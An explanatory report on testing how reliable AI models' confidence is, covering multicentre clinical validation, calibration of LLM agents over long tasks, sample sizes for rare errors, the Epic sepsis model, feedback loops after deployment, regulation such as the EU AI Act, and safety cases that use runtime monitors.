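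Developers with data from several hospitals can test a model on each hospital in turn after fitting it on the others. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* did this for a model that predicts serious harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. AUROC and slope were consistent across hospitals, but the error in the overall level of predicted risk varied. The average error was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval was wide enough that a stated 30% could mean anything from 22% to 41%. Much of the variation came from one hospital with few patients, so it may be partly due to chance.

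A fixed threshold can also behave very differently from one hospital to the next. Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, used the same threshold at four European hospitals to flag patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver:

| Hospital | Patients tested | Share with metastases | AUROC | Metastases caught | Other patients correctly cleared | Flags that were correct |
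|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaunas | 147 | 48% | 0.92 | 92% | 70% | 74% |
| Gdańsk | 255 | 42% | 0.88 | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| Pisa | 210 | 13% | 0.81 | 71% | 77% | 32% |
| Umeå | 121 | 7% | 0.83 | 38% | 95% | 33% |

Prevalence explains why most flags were wrong in Pisa. If the model had caught and cleared the same shares of patients there as in Kaunas, 32% of its flags would still have been correct. But prevalence can't explain why it wrongly flagged 30% of the other patients in Kaunas and only 5% in Umeå. All the patients without metastases in Umeå had some other liver lesion, whereas Kaunas also included people with healthy livers, so the input mix was different too. (The 38% for Umeå is only three patients out of eight.)

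Each of these hospitals had also supplied training data, so none was new to the model. On an outside dataset of 197 patients, all with metastases, the model caught 85%. Because the dataset included no patients without metastases, this test couldn't measure how many false alarms the model would raise.

Mali and colleagues also found that setting aside the most uncertain 20% of patients raised balanced accuracy from 82% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: patients with the condition who are correctly identified, and patients without it who are correctly cleared. The same cut-off might set aside 5% or 50% of patients at another hospital. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of brain-scan models for Alzheimer's disease, warns against assuming that one cut-off will work everywhere.

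A test described as "independent" can be weaker than it sounds. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty estimates for models that predict the results of radiotherapy. Excluding the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions raised the accuracy of a model for swallowing problems from 80% to over 90%. But the "independent validation" patients were a random fifth of those treated at one Dutch hospital, so the result is good evidence for using the estimates at that hospital but not elsewhere.

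### Confidence during long tasks

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, changes the conditions it works under. Each step starts from the results of earlier ones, so a wrong search at step 3 can leave the agent in an unfamiliar situation at step 20. Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give a calibrated probability that the whole task will succeed.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. In their two-step example, each step succeeds half of the time, so 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never succeeds if one step succeeds only when the other fails. In a simulated household, 62% of one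 agent's runs had no wrong step in the first 20, while multiplying the success rates of the steps gave 49%.

They therefore asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and compared the answers with the final outcomes. One pair of experiments used questions that require several searches, and the other used household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The last two columns show stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

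| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in a task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 answers. Pooling the steps hides much of this overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B's early and late errors partly cancelled, which lowered its pooled calibration error to 12.5 points. Recalibrating on all the steps together reduced the pooled error to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

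Runs that succeed tend to finish early, so a household task still going at step 45 will probably fail. The agents' stated confidence didn't reflect this. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step number alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so higher confidence was a sign of failure. But on Gemini's short question tasks, the step number was no better than chance. Testers should compare an agent's confidence with this baseline, using only what is known at the time. Using the final number of steps would make the baseline look better than it is, because nobody knows that number until the run is over.

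A warning at the end of a run may also come too late. In household runs with a mistake, the first mistake came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models reported about 85% confidence in that step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 8% to 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks could also cause both more mistakes and more failures, so these figures don't show how many runs an early warning would have saved.

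Much of the data needed for better tests doesn't exist yet. Lin and colleagues found no public collection of agent runs that covers several fields under one protocol, and most benchmarks publish only success rates. Complete runs with final outcomes would be enough to check confidence at each step, but finding where a run went wrong also requires labels for individual steps. Checking confidence at late steps takes even more runs, because few last that long. Gemini, the strongest model in these experiments, attempted only the short questions, which took it 2.7 steps on average.

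Developers also need runs in which someone intervened, because a probability of failure alone doesn't show how much stopping an agent is worth. Two agents can be equally likely to fail when one is about to open the wrong file and the other is about to email the wrong person. Stopping the second is worth much more, because the first mistake is easy to undo.

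## Rare errors and evidence from systems in use

If a hospital lets a model act alone on its most confident answers, errors among those answers must be very rare, perhaps one in 10,000. Showing that the error rate is this low takes far more cases than most test sets contain.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, which is about 3. After n cases without an error, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a limit of one in 10,000, n must be about 30,000, and every error the tester finds raises that number:

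| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Only the confident answers count towards these totals. If the model is confident enough to act alone on a fifth of scans, the tester needs 150,000 labelled scans to get 30,000 that count. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

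Small tests are just as weak at checking a very high stated confidence. Suppose a model reports 99.9% confidence but is right 99.8% of the time, so it makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies. Its expected calibration error is only 0.1 percentage points, which looks excellent. A test of 1,000 cases will contain two errors on average, but about 41% of such tests will contain one or none. To tell the two error rates apart with a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion either way, the tester needs about 16,000 cases.

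### Dependent cases and road tests

These numbers apply only if the cases are independent. Suppose the 30,000 scans come from 3,000 patients with ten scans each, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 3,000 independent cases, so it can only establish a limit of one in 1,000.

Testers who know which cases belong together can account for this in the error bars. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) had 429 eye examinations from 247 patients, so they calculated their error bars by resampling patients rather than examinations. This method doesn't account for a shared cause of failure that was absent from the test, such as a new scanner that makes the model fail on hundreds of patients in the same week.

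In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their work, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

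Measuring the death rate to within 20% is even harder, because it takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. A post on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that a hundred cars is arbitrary, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. That is right, but a fleet of that size usually exists only after release, and the developer would probably change the software many times in 14 years.

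### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

If some errors are too rare to find before release, evidence of them has to come from records of systems in use. The best-known example is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells software for health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

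Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

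Doctors had already noticed many of these cases. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

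Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four health systems. They set each threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
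|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases not counted | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. But a score of 20 would raise an alarm only in Michigan, even though every site had adjusted the model to its own patients.

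Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before the model had a usable score. In Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

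### Letting confidence decide who reviews a case

The sepsis model only alerts staff. The risk is greater when a model's confidence decides whether a person looks at a case at all. Most studies of such rules simulate them on old records.

Google DeepMind (2023) published one of the best-known rules, CoDoC, with Google Research. An ordinary threshold sends clinicians every case on which the model is unsure. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more often right in each range of the model's score. If the model is right 80% of the time in a low-confidence range and clinicians are right 75% of the time, cases in that range stay with the model.

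On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' work by two thirds. With tuberculosis scans, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial models. Google DeepMind calls these medical settings hypothetical, because no clinician worked under the rule. The simulation reuses decisions that clinicians made when they read every scan. Clinicians who saw only the scans handed over to them would get mostly hard cases and would know that the model had been unsure, and both could change how they read.

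Rothaus and colleagues tested a simpler rule for an eye disease that doctors treat with repeated injections. A commercial model gave each scan a score from 0 to 100, and scans between 33 and 64 went to a doctor. Of 412 eligible examinations, this would have handed over 89:

| | Examinations | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 89 | 22 | 25% |
| Decided by the model | 323 | 25 | 8% |
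| All | 412 | 47 | 11% |

The score clearly helped to find errors, but 25 errors, more than half of the total, remained among the cases the model would have decided. In 20 of those 25, the model recommended waiting when the patient needed an injection. The result may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers had removed 17 examinations for reasons such as a patient refusing treatment, information that a live system might not have.

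When a system must guarantee a limit on its error rate, the model can sometimes decide only a small share of cases. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) reports a retrospective test on intensive-care records in which models could decide 86% to 97% of predictions about death under a threshold that guaranteed an error rate of at most 10%. For predictions of a long stay, the main model could decide only 15% on average, even with a limit of 20%. The study also tried combining confidence with scores for the quality of the model's explanation and its agreement with guidelines, but optimising the weights left confidence as the only score in use.

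There is little prospective evidence from rules that people follow while treating patients. The largest study close to this question is PRAIM, which covered more than 460,000 women in German breast cancer screening. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the model marked exams as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and otherwise gave no prediction. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review that covers the study, reports that radiologists using the model found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than those without it, and recalled fewer women.

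These are encouraging results for a model that gives no result when its confidence is low. But two radiologists were still responsible for each exam, so PRAIM doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the exams on which the model's confidence was high. PRAIM also wasn't randomised, so some of the difference could come from which exams the radiologists read with the model.

A British study came closer to testing unreviewed decisions. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that an algorithm assessed at one hospital trust. The algorithm's diagnosis, rather than a separate uncertainty estimate, determined what happened next. Patients with suspicious lesions went straight to an appointment with a dermatologist. Another dermatologist checked the images of lesions that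 the algorithm would have discharged and of 208 that it couldn't assess.

The algorithm would have discharged 311 lesions. The checking dermatologist sent 80 of these patients to an appointment, 35 of them had a biopsy, and four had cancer that the algorithm alone would have missed. Four misses in 311 is a rate of 1.3%, but chance alone means the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. It could be higher still, because the 231 patients whom the dermatologist agreed to discharge had no biopsy. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 lesions that the algorithm would discharge, all reliably diagnosed and none cancerous.

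A hospital can find problems with a model before it affects patients by running it silently, without letting its output influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how Google did this with a mammography model on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the developers had to recalibrate the model's thresholds.

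### How people use the numbers

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person decides well, and many systems show people the model's answer and its confidence at the same time. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Research Archives*) advises doctors on such displays. It cites an experiment with 272 participants in which showing a system's accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. According to the paper, accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the model was wrong but confident.

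The experiment, first reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), was about income, not medicine. People recruited online read a few facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice rounds, each participant made 40 guesses and learned after each one whether it was right.

The model was wrong on eight of the 40. The researchers chose these cases so that it had low confidence on four and misleadingly high confidence on the other four. To find its accuracy on similar cases, they trained a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes and used the tree to sort people into groups. The odds in this table are relative to people who saw only the prediction:

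| What people saw | Average score | Odds of following a confident error | Odds of following an unconfident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The experiment supports the claim about overall accuracy, since 79.6% is not clearly better than 79.0%. It doesn't show that accuracy on similar cases is better than ordinary confidence, which scored slightly higher. Both displays beat having no model, but the 2.5-point gap between similar-case accuracy and the prediction alone is only about one and a half times its standard error.

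The claim about confident errors is misleading because both displays made people *more* likely to follow the model when it was wrong and confident. The increase was smaller with similar-case accuracy than with confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The displays helped because people followed the model more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong and unsure, so the benefit depends on how well the uncertainty estimates flag errors. If seven of the eight errors had been confident, the same display would have helped people catch only one and encouraged them to accept the other seven. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor will catch the confident mistakes that its tests of the model missed.

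*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested telling people where a model fails. In a bird-recognition task that included two types of woodpecker the model confused, people who saw only the model's predictions did worse on those woodpeckers than people who had no model. Warning people about this weakness removed the harm but did not raise accuracy over the whole task.

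Doctors may respond differently from people recruited online, but studies of doctors often measure something other than correct decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue with and without a display of its uncertainty. The display raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines.

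*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the model, but to do worse than the model alone when the model was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, however, showed no overall effect in either direction.

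### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) points out that calibration can drift after release as patients, treatments and measurements change. Detecting drift requires outcomes, which can take months or years to become known. The retrospective part of Google's mammography study followed women for 39 months, partly to count cancers that appeared between screenings.

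*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can check how well its predictions match survival at five days. This shortens the wait for outcome data, but a new treatment that only postpones death could improve five-day survival without changing 30-day survival.

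Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and a hospital rarely checks patients whom a model has cleared. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) tested a model for detecting blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 scans. The researchers knew of 81 cases, but experts had reviewed only 2.2% of the scans that counted as negative, or roughly 110. Even if 110 randomly chosen negative scans contained no missed clots, up to about 3% of all the negatives could still contain one. That would be more than 130 patients, compared with the 81 known cases.

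To find confident errors, reviewers can check a random sample of the cases that the model clears with confidence. The sample has to be random because these errors may not look suspicious to anyone. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cleared scans without finding a miss to show a miss rate below one in 1,000. At 20 scans a week, that would take almost three years.

### When treatment changes the outcome

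Acting on a model's warnings can make the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of these would deteriorate without extra treatment, along with 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. In the records, only 20% of the alerts now appear correct, although the true figure is 40%. The share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged appears to fall from 80% to 67%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or remove a model that was working.

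Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show in simulations how large this effect can be. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value. Their correction adds back the cases that the alerts prevented:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (prevented cases / all patients) / (flagged patients / all patients).

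In the example, this gives 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.40. To know that doctors prevented 20 cases, the hospital has to estimate the effect of the treatment from its records. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that the records don't contain. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

The opposite can happen too, when a prediction helps to make itself true. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with late-stage cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital reserves treatment for the others. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers and two groups of equal size, the results might be:

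| | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The model now appears to discriminate better because the hospital has withheld treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

A calibration check would detect a change here, since the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours but only 30% of patients with them survive. But without information about treatment, the check can't show whether the change is good or bad. In the earlier example, the model also became miscalibrated, but because doctors had prevented harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has not changed the outcome it predicts. They call such a model useless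 for decisions, which goes too far, because it might let doctors stop giving a treatment that doesn't work, sparing patients the side effects without changing survival.

Alerts can also change which cases a hospital records as disease. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompts both orders, a doubtful case can be recorded as sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. The researchers compared sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced and found no significant difference. This suggests that changing versions did not affect the recorded rate, but the old version was already sending alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from alerts in general.

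Developers can reduce these problems by building models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends. A doctor would then see one risk with radiotherapy and another without it. Such models are best trained on data from randomised trials. If they are trained on ordinary records, they need the same assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

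Withholding the model's output for a random sample of patients avoids most of these assumptions, because those patients' outcomes show what happens without it. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, patients may get worse care when its output is withheld. The objection is much weaker before a hospital adopts the model, because nobody relies on it yet.

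## What regulators and safety standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but it doesn't mention calibration, confidence or uncertainty and sets no numerical limit. For American medical devices, aircraft and cars, the most relevant documents are mostly drafts, proposals and voluntary standards.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, maintain it throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It does not specify which metrics to use, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

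A developer could therefore declare a model's overall accuracy without declaring how reliable its confidence is. For the invented model that reported 90% confidence on every case, the developer could truthfully declare 90% accuracy, although the model made almost twice as many errors on rare cases as its confidence implied. A regulator might still decide that "appropriate" accuracy includes reliable confidence when confidence determines whether a doctor sees a scan, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

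These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were late.

A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic model released in early 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone checking it against Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission can also limit Article 15's duties for products such as medical devices where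 existing product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval rules. When the Commission writes new aircraft rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In July 2026, the EU added machinery to the products that Article 15 doesn't cover directly, with matching requirements for machinery due by August 2028.

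The defence sector has been more specific about uncertainty. The European Defence Agency's reliability metrics include "uncertainty calibration" and the ability to identify data that differs significantly from the training data.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell higher-risk medical devices. In January 2025 it published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends what companies should submit about devices that use AI. The draft has an appendix on validating performance and an example of a model card, which is a short summary of a model and its test results.

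The draft guidance is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Draft – Not for Implementation", so it can't require a company to report calibration or reach a particular figure. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will still be guidance rather than law, but a company that ignores it may have to persuade reviewers that its own evidence is good enough.

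Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Aviation

In its second concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the technology's "particular sources of uncertainties" among the main challenges. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. But EASA describes it as a first set of objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

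In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA (2026) then released a proposed third concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent, so an uncertain system could not always hand over to a pilot on board.

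For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised the questions a regulator might ask a developer, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data. According to the summary, the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. A tool needs formal approval if people rely on its outputs for safety without verifying them, but it may need none if someone verifies the outputs fully and independently. The summary contains nothing about calibration or a model's confidence in its answers, and it gives no numerical limits.

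### Road vehicles

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for cars. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Under this standard, the carmaker sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, then tests the system against them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in vehicles and calls for a structured argument that the components are safe.

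Neither sets a general limit on calibration error. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

### Safety cases and runtime monitors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that a tester can check. DNV, which sells assurance services, describes these arguments as linking a claim such as "the system is safe" to evidence, assumptions and reasoning.

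In a safety case, an uncertainty estimator often serves as a runtime monitor, which checks the model during operation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design for automated driving. When the monitor detects a problem, it isolates the AI and the vehicle switches to a simpler, verified fallback. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a harmless object, the fallback can prevent a collision only if the network's confidence is low enough to trigger it.

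They proposed two measures for choosing the threshold:

- **Remaining error rate** is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong while its confidence is above the threshold.
- **Remaining accuracy rate** is the share that it gets right while its confidence is above the threshold.

For the invented scan model with a threshold of 90%, the remaining error rate is 4.5% and the remaining accuracy rate is 45.5%. The other half of the scans go to a doctor, who is the fallback. Reporting both rates prevents a developer from making a model look safe by having it send nearly every case to the fallback.

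However, a low remaining error rate doesn't make the whole system safe, because the fallback can fail too.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route. A neural network uses camera images to classify the next 10 metres as clear or not clear. When it classifies them as clear, a monitor, which is an ensemble of other networks using the same camera, estimates the probability that the classification is wrong. If that probability is above a threshold, the shuttle slows down and a radar system takes over the braking.

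The company wants to show that the shuttle fails to stop for at most 100 of every million obstacles it meets. It assumes that the shuttle always stops when the first network sees an obstacle. The rest of the argument (with invented numbers) might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The first network misses at most 0.5% of obstacles | Recorded drives with labelled obstacles |
| The monitor flags at least 99% of those misses | Recorded drives where the first network missed an obstacle |
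| The radar system fails on at most 0.4% of flagged obstacles | Trials on a closed track |
| The monitor flags at most 0.1% of clear stretches | Recorded drives without obstacles |

If m is the first network's miss rate, d the share of misses the monitor flags and f the radar system's failure rate,

share of obstacles the shuttle fails to stop for = m × [(1 − d) + d × f].

Out of a million obstacles, the first network misses 5,000. The monitor fails to flag 50 of these, and the radar system fails on about 20 of the rest. These failures total about 70, below the limit of 100.

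The last claim in the table limits false alarms. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle passes 2,000 stretches an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means two needless slowdowns an hour, and a rate of 1% means 20. Sudden slowing annoys passengers and can cause a car behind to hit the shuttle, so the safety case has to cover false alarms as well as missed errors.

To flag 99% of misses while flagging only 0.1% of clear stretches, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.9999, assuming its scores for misses and for clear stretches follow bell curves of equal width. The best uncertainty score that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested on generated code reached 0.70. Obstacles may be much easier to check than code, but a monitor that is only better than average won't be enough.

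Gathering evidence for the monitor also takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that it flags at least 99% of misses, the company needs about 300 misses, all of them flagged, and the first network would have to meet about 60,000 obstacles to produce that many. If the company shows each of the three figures in the formula with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong could still be as high as 15%.

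### When the monitor fails together with the model

Because real misses are rare, the company might test the monitor with artificial ones. For every recorded obstacle, it would replace the first network's answer with "clear" and check whether the monitor flags the error. If the monitor flagged 99% of these errors, that would support the second claim, provided the first network's real mistakes were spread evenly over all conditions.

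But low sun can dazzle the camera that both the first network and the monitor use. For a million obstacles, the results (also invented) might be:

| | Low sun | Other conditions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Artificial misses the monitor doesn't flag | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Real misses by the first network | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Real misses the monitor doesn't flag | 900 | 8 | 908 |

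The last row is based on the assumption that, within each condition, the monitor flags the same share of real misses as artificial ones. Even so, it fails to flag 18% of real misses overall, compared with 1% of artificial ones, because most real misses happen in the conditions where the monitor performs worst. With radar system failures included, the shuttle would fail to stop for about 924 obstacles in a million, more than nine times the limit.

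The company could keep the shuttle off the road when the sun is low. In the remaining conditions, the shuttle would fail to stop for only about 16 obstacles in a million. But this works only if the company knows low sun is the problem. ISO 21448 therefore also asks developers to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

A monitor with a different sensor, such as a laser scanner, would share fewer causes of failure with the first network. It could still share some, such as heavy fog or mistakes in the labels used to train both. The safety case therefore needs to show how often the monitor misses the first network's mistakes, based on tests that include difficult conditions.

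This argument doesn't depend on calibration. If the monitor's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, the company could double the threshold and the shuttle would behave identically. A rule that capped ECE would therefore not make this shuttle safe. Calibration would matter if the shuttle used the probability to choose its speed, since miscalibrated probabilities would make it slow down too much or too little.

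### Choosing an estimator to fit the requirement

In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) tried to connect high-level safety requirements with the choice of uncertainty estimator. Their five-step framework involves turning a requirement into criteria for accepting an estimator, using those criteria to choose one, and then planning and running the tests. They presented it partly as a way to produce the technical evidence that the EU's planned AI rules would require.

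One example requirement is that a model must not outline structures on a CT scan unless it is "99.5% certain". An overconfident model could meet this requirement and still make many mistakes, so the tester needs to set a limit on actual errors among the outlines the model releases. The tester also has to decide how far off an outline can be before it counts as an error.

Another requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave a factory with a defect. This already limits actual errors, but whether an estimator meets it depends on the defect rate. If 1% of products are defective, the estimator must miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the defective ones. If a worn machine raises the defect rate to 4%, an estimator that only just met the limit before, and still misses the same share of defects, would let through about four defective products in 10,000.

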